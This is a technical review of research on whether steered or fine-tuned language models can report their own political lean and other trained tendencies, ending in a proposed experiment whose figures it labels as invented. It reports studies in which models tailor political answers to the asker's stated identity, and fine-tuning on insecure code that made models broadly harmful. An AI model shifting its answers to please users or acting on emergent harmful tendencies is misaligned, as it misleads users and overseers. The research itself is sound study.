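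The drop for a conservative asker was 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. Claiming to be a university researcher made almost no difference. Törnberg and Schimmel also measured how far the models' answers were from those of each party's voters, and on that measure the rightward shift was 8 times as large as the leftward one. The contrast is smaller in percentage points, at 28 to 62 rightward and 10 to 17 leftward, partly because the models started closer to the Democratic end and had less room to move that way.

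One explanation is that the models already assume a left-leaning asker. Before answering 30 very partisan questions, each model had to state which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker's identity was not stated, the models chose the answer that Democrats favoured 75% of the time and the one that Republicans favoured 11% of the time. They chose the Democratic answer 87% of the time for a progressive asker and 19% of the time for a conservative one. In a separate test, 94% of the models' descriptions of an unidentified asker mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic.

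The models may also have treated "As a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it can't be the main cause because the models that began furthest left moved furthest right. That argument is weak because models that were all imitating a conservative would end up in roughly the same place, so those that started furthest left would also move furthest. The correlation of 0.80 between starting point and movement also comes from only six models. The models' guesses about what the asker wanted are better evidence, although a model's account of why it answers as it does may be wrong.

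The experimenter can use the same question to check whether a steering vector has changed the model's picture of its user, by asking the steered model in a separate copy of the conversation which answer the user wants to hear. If the model guessed the Republican answer 11% of the time before rightward steering and 60% after, an attempt to please the user could explain some of the shift in both its policy answers and its self-description.

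The experimenter should also use the same asker to measure the model's lean and to get its self-description. A model might call itself liberal to a researcher and conservative to a Republican, and both descriptions could be accurate if its policy answers changed in the same way. If the experimenter measured its lean only from its answers to the researcher, the second description would look like a mistake.

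### Opinions on paper and votes on real proposals

Two reasonable measures of lean can give different results even with the same asker. Barmettler found this when he compared a Swiss election questionnaire with real referenda. For each of eight leading models, he calculated the rank correlation between how far right a party stood and how often the model agreed with it. The average was −0.77 on the questionnaire, so agreement fell steadily from left to right. On the referenda it was 0.34, and none of the eight individual correlations was statistically significant.

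Agreement with the Social Democrats was 37 percentage points lower on the referenda than on the questionnaire, and agreement with the centre-right FDP was 6 points lower. Part of the overall drop comes from the format, since the questionnaire offered four answers and the referenda only yes or no. Barmettler attributes the larger drop for the left mainly to left-wing parties recommending change more often. A model that agrees with progressive principles but rejects many specific proposals would agree less with the left on referenda without having become more right-wing.

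The correlation between a model's position on the questionnaire and its votes was −0.25. With only eight models, that figure is compatible with a true value as high as about 0.5. The models may also have relied on memory of the results. GPT-5.4 matched the public's decision on 97.9% of the referenda, and its training data probably included news coverage of the results. Barmettler found no significant drop in agreement for votes held after a model's release, but there were few of them. The language of the question also mattered. Mistral's model voted yes on 17% of the proposals in German. In Romansh, it refused to answer 42% of them and voted yes on 82% of the rest.

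A score in the middle of a scale can be just as hard to interpret. *Navigating the digital spectrum* submitted 372 sets of random answers to the Political Compass Test's website to work out how the test calculates its scores. The study also rearranged the answer options, so a model that guesses at random or always picks the first option scores exactly at the centre on average. Small models that scored near the centre may therefore have been responding weakly to the questions rather than holding moderate views.

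Steering could create the same illusion. If a model normally scores −4 and a strong rightward vector makes half its answers random, its score will move towards −2 even if the other half don't change. The experimenter might record this as a successful shift to the right. A leftward vector that damaged the answers equally would also move the score to the right, so testing both signs helps expose the problem.

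A vector that makes the model agree more often could also move the score. Törnberg and Schimmel counted 36 Political Compass propositions on which agreement is the right-wing answer and 20 on which it is the left-wing one. On their scale from −2 to 2, a model that simply agreed with every proposition would score about 0.26, slightly right of centre. The same tendency might lead it to say yes when asked whether it is a conservative. Its measured lean and its self-description would then match, although neither would reflect a conservative view. Reversing the wording of half the propositions would reveal the tendency.

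An experimenter should therefore decide before steering which policy answers the self-rating has to match, and include answers on both general principles and specific proposals. Suppose rightward steering raises the self-rating and moves the model's answers on taxation in principle, but doesn't change its votes on actual tax bills. The rating would then describe the model's stated opinions but would be a poor guide to how it would vote on a bill.

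## When a tendency is trained in and the model describes it

Fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples, can shift the model's tendencies, as a steering vector can. Fine-tuned models can sometimes describe a tendency they learned this way, even though none of the examples described it. These cases help interpret a steered model's self-description because in some of them fine-tuning works much like adding a vector.

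### Descriptions that nobody trained

In the best-known demonstration, *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to prefer risky options to safe ones, using only examples of choices. Lindsey recounts that when they asked a model about its predisposition in choosing between two lotteries, it answered "risk-seeking". According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model fine-tuned on code with security flaws could also state that it wrote insecure code. The prompts contained no examples of the behaviour, so the models could not have inferred it from their own text.

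Betley and colleagues wrote that the model might be introspecting when it answers, or that its behaviour and its description might be "two different effects of the same training data" (quoted in Morris and Plunkett, 2025, *Tests of LLM Introspection Need to Rule Out Causal Bypassing*). In the second case, the examples teach the model to choose risky options and separately make it more likely to call itself risk-seeking. The description would then be accurate, but it would stay the same if something later made the model cautious.

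Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure code, which made the models broadly harmful. They then tried to reverse the change by fine-tuning the models on correct answers or secure code. Across 15 versions of the models, measured harmfulness and self-rated harmfulness had a rank correlation of 0.79.

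In the trivia models, however, the second round of training lowered self-ratings more than measured harmfulness. The average self-rating fell from 0.62 to 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1, while harmfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.43. The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. The two scales are not directly comparable, because the harmfulness test counted only the worst of ten replies to each prompt. Still, the retraining seems to have repaired the smaller models' self-descriptions more than their behaviour, which is easier to explain if training affected each separately than if the models were introspecting.

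Models also describe themselves poorly when nobody has just trained in a strong tendency. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked twelve models to predict how often they would do things such as abandon a correct answer under pressure. On average, the predictions correlated with the models' behaviour at only 0.04. When the same models answered the question about AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.16. Fine-tuning a model on records of its own behaviour improved its predictions of that behaviour, but it also changed the behaviour, so the predictions partly described how the model had behaved before.

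### Fine-tuning that acts like a vector

Most of these experiments used a cheap form of fine-tuning called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on, or adapter. If a layer normally multiplies its input x by a weight matrix W, the adapted layer computes

h = Wx + cBAx

where c is a fixed scale. The matrix A condenses x into r numbers, and B turns them back into a full-length vector. If r is 1, A is a single row a and B a single column b, so all the adapter can add is

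c(a · x)b

This is a steering vector b whose strength depends on the input. With a larger r, the adapter could add quite different vectors to different inputs.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that this kind of fine-tuning often has much the same effect as adding a steering vector. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B on risky or safe choices using a rank-64 adapter on a single layer. They then examined what the adapter added to 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all of the 40 additions lay along the same line. When they trained a steering vector on the choices instead, the model described its attitude to risk at least as well as it had with the adapter.

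Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended this to insecure code and to a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word. The table shows how often the models gave the expected description of what they had learned:

| What the researchers trained | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
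|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter with r = 32 in every layer | 100% | 82% | 72% | 68% |
| Adapter with r = 1 in one layer | 100% | 85% | 66% | 56% |
| One steering vector | 100% | 87% | 66% | 61% |

The second and third rows should be similar, since an adapter with r = 1 is nearly a steering vector. The comparison with the first row is more informative, and it shows that the single vector recovered most of the self-description. These figures count only descriptions, so they don't show whether the vector changed the models' behaviour by the same amount.

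The vectors for risk and for insecure code were almost perpendicular. Using one in place of the other produced the expected description only 10–22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" rather than developing a unified awareness. But an introspective model could produce the same result, because the two vectors would carry different tendencies and one mechanism could report both.

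### One vector, two explanations

Lindsey takes Wang and colleagues' result as a sign that models' awareness of their own propensities comes partly from an introspective mechanism. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* says only that this self-knowledge may be related to detecting injected concepts. Wang and colleagues offer a simpler hypothesis, that the original model already represents a general concept such as risk, that many of its circuits use this representation, and that training finds a vector that activates it.

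A single vector could encourage risky choices and separately make the word "risk" more likely in the model's self-description. It could also produce the description through introspection, with the model tracking its own tendency toward risk. Finding that one vector causes both the behaviour and the description therefore doesn't show which explanation is correct.

Some details favour a shared cause for the tendency and the model's description of it. When Wang and colleagues compared the direction learned from safe choices with the model's output words, eight of the ten closest matches concerned caution or reduction, including "cautious" and "lowering". They also added their trained risk vector at the last token before the answer, where it could affect the next word most directly. Bozoukov and colleagues' questions included "Which do you prefer: risk or safety?", which gives as an option the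 word that the vector may make more likely. The same is true of "Are you liberal or conservative?" when the vector is political.

However, models do not always describe the tendencies they are trained to have. Wang and colleagues also trained the model to make risky choices only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. It did so almost perfectly on new examples, even when they had trained only one constant vector, but it mostly failed to report that it had a trigger. A tendency may be easier to describe when the model already has a concept that matches it.

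### Preferences too arbitrary to guess

A better test would give the model a tendency that no single word describes. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth buying a flat. Each character's options differed in five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height, and the researchers gave each attribute a random weight p between −100 and 100. The character always chose the option with the higher value of

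U = Σ pᵢxᵢ

where xᵢ is the option's score on attribute i. The models saw 50 choices per character but never the weights.

In separate conversations, the models then reported how heavily they weighted each attribute. These reports correlated at 0.54 and 0.50 with the weights that best explained the models' choices. Before fine-tuning, the same models' reports correlated with those weights at only 0.10 and −0.01, so the models could not have answered from common sense. A vector that favours the word "cautious" could make a model call itself cautious, but it is hard to see how a word association would lead it to report that Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −40. Plunkett and colleagues leave open whether the models introspected or learned to report their weights as a side effect of learning to choose.

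Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, repeated the experiment on the open-weight Qwen3 models, whose internal workings they could examine. They again trained on choices for 100 characters and never on reports. For each character, they estimated the model's actual weights from 16 choices and averaged its stated weights over 24 reports, with every choice and report in its own context. They call a model faithful if its reports match its choices. The 32-billion-parameter model learned to choose well before its reports became accurate:

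| Training step | Correlation of choices with the intended weights | Correlation of reports with choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

At step 1,000, the model had a strong tendency but could barely describe it, so training in a behaviour does not automatically produce an accurate description of it. The model's descriptions became accurate later, which may have happened because it began to use its decision weights when reporting, or because further training stored a second copy of those weights for reports.

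The delay may be specific to this setup. When Atkinson and colleagues tested the same training run with written reasoning on, the reports stayed comparatively accurate throughout, perhaps because the model could work through a choice before describing it. In Gemma 4 31B, reports either improved together with choices or stayed poor. Reports can also be systematically related to behaviour and still be wrong about it. The 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen models learned to choose well, but their reports ended up negatively correlated with their choices, which nobody has explained. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) describes another inverse relationship, between models' endorsement of unbiased judgement and their behaviour on a test of implicit bias, and attributes it to a common origin in training.

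How well the model reports its preferences seems to depend on where it stores them. In the 32-billion-parameter model, removing the adapter layer by layer affected the faithful version five or six layers earlier than the unfaithful one. A 14-billion-parameter model that reported poorly after training on all 40 layers did much better when the researchers trained only the first 10, 15 or 20. Training only later layers did not help. Atkinson and colleagues suspect that the preferences have to be available before the model reaches the layers that turn information into words. A political vector added in a late layer could also come too late for the model to report it, just as Llama 3.1 8B could not compare the strengths of late injections.

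### Do choices and reports use the same components?

Atkinson and colleagues then looked for a sign of faithful reporting that does not depend on reading the reports. A shared cause in the training data leaves a report ungrounded if the data create two separate mechanisms. But if the same internal components produce both the choice and the report, a change to those components should affect both. The researchers tested for this in four steps:

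1. They froze the model as it was at the early and late training steps, and added a small adapter to each, trained on one new character. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the late version reported accurately.
2. They turned the small adapter up from off to on in seven stages while the model made choices. For each of the adapter's outputs, they multiplied its size by how much a small increase in it would change the model's answer. The average over the stages estimates how much that output contributes to choosing.
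3. They repeated this while the model reported its weights.
4. They compared the two lists of scores, d for choosing and r for reporting, using their cosine similarity, (d · r) / (‖d‖‖r‖). This equals 1 if the same outputs matter in the same proportions, and is near 0 if the two lists are unrelated.

The average similarity was 0.34 in faithful models and 0.08 in unfaithful ones (95% confidence interval for the difference, 0.16 to 0.36). The most important layer for reporting was layer 38 in both groups. For choosing, it was layer 38 in the faithful models and layer 49 in the unfaithful ones.

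These scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested the adapter directly. They switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the adapter's effect on the other task returned. Faithful models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than unfaithful ones to recover the same share. This is the best evidence so far that an accurate report can depend on the same parts of a model as the behaviour it describes.

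The score is a much weaker test of any individual model. Scores varied widely, with a standard deviation of 0.26 among faithful models and 0.10 among unfaithful ones. If both groups follow bell curves, a randomly chosen faithful model would score higher than a randomly chosen unfaithful one only about 82% of the time. Atkinson and colleagues acknowledge that a low score is not strong evidence against faithfulness. A model could also score low because it reports accurately by a separate route.

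The similarity might reflect longer training rather than faithfulness itself, because every faithful model was built on the late version and every unfaithful model on the early one. The researchers partly addressed this confound by comparing the 100 original characters within the early version, whose reports were accurate for some characters and not others. The correlation between similarity and accuracy was 0.20, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.38. This is the right comparison for ruling out the confound, but it gives only weak support for a link between similarity and faithfulness. The reports also concerned invented characters with simple preferences over five attributes, which is quite different from a model describing its own politics.

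Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found a similar pattern in models they had trained to explain themselves. They taught Qwen3 8B to say whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would change if they removed a hint, while keeping its answers close to those of the original model. The training explanations described the original model's behaviour, but where the trained model behaved differently, its explanations matched its own behaviour 79% of the time.

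Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one question into another, one layer and token at a time, and measured the effects on the answer and on the explanation. Across those positions, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model given the same explanations without the constraint on its answers and 0.20 in the original model. The link was less clear for the answer the model gave without the hint. In that case, copying activations moved the answer and the explanation together in one direction but not in the other.

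An experimenter could make the same kind of comparison for a steered political lean. They would increase the vector's strength gradually from zero and score each attention head after the steered layer separately for its contribution to the change in policy answers and to the change in the self-description. Both questions would again use lettered options in changing order. The experimenter would then leave the vector on and reset the heads that matter most for policy to their unsteered outputs. If this undid 80% of the shift in policy answers and 70% of the shift in the self-description, the policy answers and the self-description would depend largely on the same components. If it undid only 5% of the shift in the self-description, the vector would be changing the self-description largely through other components, as direct pull predicts. Some overlap is likely because both questions are about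 politics, so the experimenter would again need the question about another assistant's politics as a control, with the same heads reset.

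## A full test on political lean and what each result would mean

Nobody appears to have steered a model's political lean and then separated the possible causes of its self-description. The design below combines parts of published experiments, and all the results in its worked examples are invented.

The model could be Gemma 3 27B, since yes-or-no detection of injected concepts has mostly failed in models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each run opens with a policy question, such as one about the minimum wage, and a reply. The experimenter then asks the model for a rating from 1 (extremely liberal) to 7 (extremely conservative) and averages the seven possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gives it.

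| Part | Settings | Published result behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Vector | Conservative minus liberal; formal minus casual; 20 random vectors of the same length | In *Don't Ask*, some random vectors moved a mood rating more than the mood's own vector did |
| Dose | −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, where positive doses push right | In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, a model sometimes detected both a vector and its reverse |
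| Timing | Throughout, or only during the opening question and reply | In *Latent Introspection*, a model reported injections after the steering had stopped |
| Reply | Written freely, or inserted by the experimenter with a left-wing, neutral or right-wing position | Lindsey found that a vector made a model more willing to accept an inserted word |
| Person rated | The model, the user, or a third person with fixed views | Lederman and Mahowald found that steered models also reported injections in another model |
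| Observer | An unsteered copy that reads the same transcript | Binder and colleagues found that a model predicted its own answers better than a stronger model did |
| Persona prompt | Political views described in the prompt, with the same effect on policy answers as the vector | Singh and colleagues found that models often mistook strange prompts for injections |

The conservative-minus-liberal vector pushes the model right at positive doses and left at negative ones. The model's answers stay coherent up to a dose of 2. The formal-minus-casual vector is a demanding control because Tam found that formal style is one of the features of the partisan direction.

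The full test requires 22,200 runs, but they are short and take little compute. The two named vectors, with four non-zero doses, two timings, four kinds of reply and three people to rate, give 192 combinations, and the unsteered model adds 12. With 50 opening questions for each combination, that makes 10,200 runs. The random vectors are tested with only the neutral reply and the two largest doses, which adds 12,000.

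### Confirming that the lean has moved

Before looking at any self-rating, the experimenter has to show that the vector changes the model's political lean. This takes separate runs with the same starting point and steering, in which the experimenter asks policy questions instead of asking for a self-rating. If the steering stops before the rating question, it must also stop before the policy questions. Otherwise the experimenter would compare the self-rating with a lean that the model no longer has when it rates itself.

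The experimenter should choose the layer and doses using half of the policy questions and measure the lean on the other half. Choosing the settings that give the largest self-ratings would make a chance result look like self-knowledge.

A judge model can score the answers, but it needs careful instructions. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues told their judge to consider only the substance of the political position, and not to infer a direction from emotional tone, aggression, party names, political keywords or the topic. Without such a rule, the judge could mistake a vector that only adds Republican vocabulary for one that changes the model's positions.

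The vector may also carry the directional meaning of "right". Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with either right-leaning or left-leaning answers. They asked the resulting models 160 forced-choice questions about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork or stir a pot. Models trained on right-leaning material came to prefer right, clockwise and starboard, and those trained on left-leaning material came to prefer left and counterclockwise. Choices between east and west did not change. The experimenter should ask the steered model a few such questions and keep the words "left" and "right" out of the rating scale.

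### What shuffled answer codes remove

The rating question should use letters for the seven positions and change their order between trials. Suppose position m appears beside letter k. Ignoring rescaling, the score the model gives to that letter is roughly

score = q(m) + αv · u_k

where q(m) measures how well the position fits the question, in the model's processing, and u_k is the output vector for the letter. The second term is a pull on the letter itself. It may favour C over F, but it doesn't depend on which position C stands for. If every position appears equally often beside every letter, averaging the scores adds the same amount to all seven, and the pull cancels. A direct push on the word "conservative" has no effect either, because the model does not output that word.

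Shuffling can't remove an effect of the vector on q(m). The model has to process the descriptions to choose a letter, and the vector may make the conservative one seem a better fit for almost any question. When that description moves from C to F, this advantage moves with it. The preference for "clockwise" in Graham and colleagues' models shows that an association can reach well beyond a single word. Because this effect depends on the description's meaning, the experimenter has to look for it by asking the model about other people.

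### What each explanation predicts

The table shows what each of five explanations predicts when steering the model to the right has moved its policy answers to the right. The text of the reply is the same at every dose in all columns except the last.

| Explanation | Self-rating | Ratings of other people | If steering stops before the question | Persona and vector with equal policy lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
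| Output inference | Follows the inserted reply, not the dose | Little change | Still follows the reply | Equal if the replies lean equally |
| Direct pull* | Moves right | Move right as well | Mostly disappears | Vector moves it further |
| General sensitivity to irregularity | Changes with the size of the dose, not its sign | May change in the same way | May persist | A strange prompt may have a similar effect |
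| Moving yardstick | Moves less than the policy answers, or not at all | Move left | Persists if the perceived centre stays shifted | Persona moves it further if it leaves the centre in place |
| Introspective tracking* | Moves right | Little change | Persists while the policy answers stay shifted | Equal |

The asterisks mark two explanations that behaviour alone cannot always separate. Ordinary direct pull should affect the ratings of other people too, which makes it easy to recognise. But a vector might consist of two parts,

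v = v_policy + v_self

one of which changes the policy answers and the other the way the model describes itself. Kocielnik and colleagues' results on risk-taking make this a realistic possibility, since some of their vectors changed questionnaires without changing behaviour and others did the reverse. A vector with both parts could match every prediction in the bottom row. The self-rating would be correct, but it would stay the same if someone removed v_policy and the policy answers went back to normal.

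To rule this out, the experimenter needs to intervene inside the model, for example by resetting the attention heads that carry the policy shift and checking whether the self-rating also returns to normal. Even if it does, the model may not represent its lean as its own state. Singh and colleagues compare this with the bimetallic strip in a thermostat, which bends reliably with temperature. Calling the strip a representation of temperature adds little unless the system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

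General sensitivity to irregularity is easier to separate from tracking, because it doesn't depend on the political direction of the steering. A model that reacts to any disturbance might give more cautious or more extreme ratings, but there is no reason to expect its ratings to move right when it is steered right and left when it is steered left.

### A worked regression

A simple way to separate the effect of the vector from the effect of the text is to fit

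rating = a + b · dose + c · lean of text

where a judge scores the lean of the model's reply from −3 (left) to 3 (right). Here b is the change in the rating for each unit of dose when the text stays the same, and c is the change for each unit of lean in the text when the dose stays the same.

Suppose the model writes its replies freely, and the averages are as follows:

| Dose | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
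|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lean of text | −3 | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Self-rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The rating rises by one point per unit of dose, which looks like a strong result. But the lean of the text is always 1.5 times the dose, so the formula reduces to

rating = a + (b + 1.5c) · dose

The data show only that b + 1.5c = 1. If the vector causes the whole effect, b is 1 and c is 0. If the text causes the whole effect, b is 0 and c is about 0.67. Values of 0.4 for both fit equally well, and collecting more data of this kind would not reveal which explanation is right.

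Real replies would not follow the dose so exactly, so a statistics program would produce an estimate of b, but that estimate could be badly wrong. Suppose the whole effect really comes from the text, the true lean of the replies varies around the pattern in the table with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the judge's scores contain random errors with a standard deviation of 0.6. The regression would give a b of about 0.8 and a c of about 0.13. It would attribute most of the text's effect to the dose, because the judge measures the text imperfectly while the experimenter knows the dose exactly. More runs would make the estimates more precise but would not correct this error.

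Inserted replies solve the problem, because the experimenter can combine any text with any dose:

| Inserted reply | Dose −2 | Dose 0 | Dose 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-wing (−3) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Neutral (0) | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Right-wing (3) | 4.4 | 5.2 | 6.0 |

Across each row, the text stays the same and the rating rises by 1.6 over four units of dose, so b is 0.4. The rating rises by 2.4 down each column, where the dose is fixed and the text's lean increases by six units, so c is also 0.4. Freely written replies produced only the cells on the diagonal from 2.0 to 6.0, where dose and lean change together.

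The formula assumes that a right-wing reply has the same effect at every dose. But the model might ignore replies that conflict with its steered state, and then the rows would have different slopes. The experimenter can test for this by adding a term for dose multiplied by lean to the formula.

### Subtracting other people and other vectors

A b of 0.4 rules out an explanation based only on the visible text, but direct pull could produce the same figure. The experimenter therefore repeats the regression for the user and the third person, and for the formal-minus-casual vector. *Don't Ask* compared models' ratings of themselves and of the user only without steering, so nobody knows how large these other slopes would be. The invented values of b might be:

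| Vector | Model rates itself | Model rates the user | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative minus liberal | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Formal minus casual | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

More than half of the effect on the self-rating also appears when the model rates the user, so it isn't specific to self-description. The remaining 0.18 could include a general tendency for steering to affect self-ratings more. The formal vector gives an estimate of that tendency, 0.03, and subtracting it leaves

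(0.40 − 0.22) − (0.07 − 0.04) = 0.15

Subtracting both 0.22 and 0.07 from 0.40 would be a mistake because part of the effect on the user's rating may come from the same general tendency, and the experimenter would then subtract that part twice.

With a slope of 0.15, the rating changes by 0.6 points between the strongest leftward and rightward doses. If each of the four slopes has an independent standard error of 0.03, the 0.15 estimate has a standard error of 0.06 and a 95% interval from about 0.03 to 0.27. The effect is probably real but might be very small.

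The 20 random vectors provide another check. For each one, the experimenter calculates the absolute difference between the self and user slopes, because a random vector's sign is arbitrary, and compares it with the political vector's difference for the same neutral reply. If the political vector were no different from the random ones, its difference would exceed all 20 of theirs about 5% of the time (1 in 21).

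If the third person's rating also rises under rightward steering, the pattern fits a pull toward conservative answers. If it falls, the perceived centre has probably moved right with the model. The experimenter should then correct for that shift by subtracting the third person's slope from the self-rating's.

These subtractions can still remove too little or too much. A steering vector influences an answer more when the model is unsure, so a user who has plainly stated their politics makes a poor comparison. The user should give about as much evidence of their views as the model has given of its own. A model might also use its own views to guess the user's, as people often do. Its rating of the user would then shift even when it reports its own lean accurately, and the subtraction would remove part of a real effect.

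The timing condition can help show what the remaining 0.15 represents. If steering stops before the question and the policy answers stay as far right, but the 0.15 falls to 0.01, the model still has the lean but no longer reports it. That result favours direct pull over tracking. If the policy answers also return to normal, an unchanged self-rating would be correct.

### Steering only economic policy

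A sharper test is to shift only the model's economic views, then ask it to rate its economic and social views separately. A model that has simply adopted the label "conservative" should rate both as conservative.

This is a good test because Americans' economic and social views usually go together. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) cites research that describes the two as correlated but distinct, with libertarians on the right economically and on the left socially, and communitarians the reverse. Someone who read only a model's argument for lower taxes would reasonably guess that the model is somewhat conservative on social questions too. Output inference therefore predicts some movement in both ratings, and so does a general pull toward "conservative".

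The experimenter needs questions that are clearly economic. *Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (2026) defines economic conservatism as support for markets, lower taxes, deregulation and limited government. It counts a claim as ideologically contested only when the disagreement comes directly from the divide between government intervention and market freedom, not whenever the claim is politically controversial. The same rule would exclude a question about the economic effects of abortion law from the economic set.

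Building separate vectors is routine. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), for example, trained one for each ideological axis at each of five layers. It is harder to keep their effects separate. When Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on economics, its answers on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment also moved in the direction of the training. A vector's effects could spread in a similar way, and Hu and colleagues found that economic and civil directions overlapped strongly in an early layer.

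The amount of spread may depend on how the experimenter builds the vector. In *Steering Geometry*, Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026) made vectors for 20 human values that psychologists arrange in a circle, with compatible values close together and conflicting ones opposite. When they built the vectors from average differences between contrasting answers, the similarities between vectors had a rank correlation of up to 0.51 with the circular arrangement. Vectors optimised directly to produce a target behaviour steered about as well, but their similarities had little correlation with the arrangement. Where the match was better, steering toward one value also strengthened compatible values and weakened opposing ones. Steering with an economic vector made from average differences might therefore also shift a model's social views. An optimised vector might not, but Abootorabi and colleagues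 suspect that such vectors rely on shortcuts, which would make them a poor basis for claims about a model's political lean.

One remedy is to remove from the economic vector v_e whatever lies along the social direction v̂_s, a vector of length 1:

v′ = v_e − (v_e · v̂_s)v̂_s

This removes the overlap at the steered layer, but later layers could bring it back, so the experimenter still has to measure both kinds of policy answer. Suppose v′ produces these shifts:

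| | Economic | Social |
|---|---|---|
| Policy answers | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Self-rating, if it follows the lean | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Self-rating, if one general shift affects both | 0.9 | 0.8 |

The social vector should give the reverse pattern. A harder test applies the economic vector to the right and the social vector to the left in the same run. If the policy answers shift accordingly, a model whose self-description follows its lean should report moving right on the economic scale and left on the social one. A single pull toward either label cannot produce that result, but separate pulls for economic and social labels could, so the model should also rate the user on both scales.

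The persona prompts need the same care. Bućan and colleagues wrote some personas with an economic position and no social one, which suits this test. But matching on economics does not guarantee a match on other subjects. When Graham and colleagues put five of their right-leaning examples in GPT-4.1's prompt instead of fine-tuning it, its economic answers moved almost as far as after fine-tuning, but its answers on most other subjects moved little.

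Prompts can move a model's answers in the opposite direction from the one intended. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025), a left-libertarian description moved Qwen2.5 7B's economic answers 2.83 points to the right. Such a prompt would be a useful extra condition. If the model then called itself economically left-wing, it would be repeating its instructions, but if its self-rating moved right, the rating would match its answers.

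### Predicting answers to unseen questions

The experimenter can also ask the steered model to predict its answers to specific questions that have not come up in the conversation. For each of 200 issues, the experimenter asks for a prediction in one run, such as whether the model would support or oppose a cap on rents, and asks for its actual view in a separate run with the same steering. Neither run contains the answer from the other.

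Overall accuracy would be misleading. Suppose the rightward-steered model takes the right-wing side on 140 issues and the left-wing side on 60. Anyone who knew the vector pushed right could score 70% by predicting "right" every time. The 60 exceptions are more informative, because guessing from the political label gets all of them wrong. Steered models do produce exceptions, as Tam's did on enlarging the Supreme Court.

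| Who predicts | Correct on the 140 right-wing answers | Correct on the 60 left-wing answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who always predicts "right" | 140 | 0 | 70% |
| Unsteered copy, told that the model leans right | 135 | 15 | 75% |
| Steered model | 130 | 40 | 85% |

In this example, the steered model has information about its answers beyond its general lean. The test should also have it predict how another assistant would answer the same questions. If those predictions match the steered model's own answers as well as its self-predictions do, the vector has probably changed how the model judges the issues generally, and the model's success at predicting itself doesn't depend on information about itself.

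The model could pass this test by answering the political question itself and reporting that answer as its prediction. "Would you support a rent cap?" is nearly the same question as "Should there be a rent cap?", and the steering vector would affect both answers in the same way. This self-simulation would give the model privileged access without requiring it to represent its own state.

The experimenter could also ask about a property of the model's answers, such as whether a reply would mention costs before benefits, or on how many of ten listed issues the model would take the conservative side. Giving the steered opinion would not be enough to answer these questions, though self-simulation could still succeed. Binder and colleagues' models had trouble predicting features of longer outputs, so failure on these questions would be weak evidence that the model cannot identify its lean.

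The practical value of the model's predictions also depends on what else an auditor can do. In discussing a study of trained preferences, Singh and colleagues note that an observer who can freely sample the model's choices can estimate things that an observer limited to one conversation cannot. An auditor who can ask the steered model all 200 questions doesn't need its predictions. They would help most when the relevant answers are hard to collect, such as an agent's decisions during a long task.

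### Reading a null result

If rightward steering changes the policy answers but not the self-rating, the experimenter should check the persona condition before concluding that the model cannot detect its lean. If the persona doesn't change the rating either, the question cannot reveal a lean. If the persona raises the rating by 1.2 points, the question can reveal one, so the unchanged rating under steering may mean that the model cannot detect its own lean.

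The range of effects that the data rule out matters more than the lack of statistical significance. An estimated effect of 0.1 points with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 0.4 would rule out anything larger than a third of the persona's effect. An interval from −0.9 to 1.1 would rule out almost nothing of interest. The experimenter should decide in advance how small an effect must be to count as practically absent.

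The self-rating can also stay flat because the model's rating scale has shifted. If the third person's rating falls by a point while the self-rating stays the same, the difference between the two has changed, so the result is not null.

The model might also hold the information internally without it reaching the answer. *Latent Introspection* found that the probability of "yes" after an injection approached 100% when read at around layers 58 to 62 of 64, then dropped sharply before the output. The experimenter should also read the self-rating at intermediate layers. A shift there would suggest that later layers suppress the report. Detecting the lean with a separately trained probe would be much weaker evidence, since the model may not use what the probe reads.

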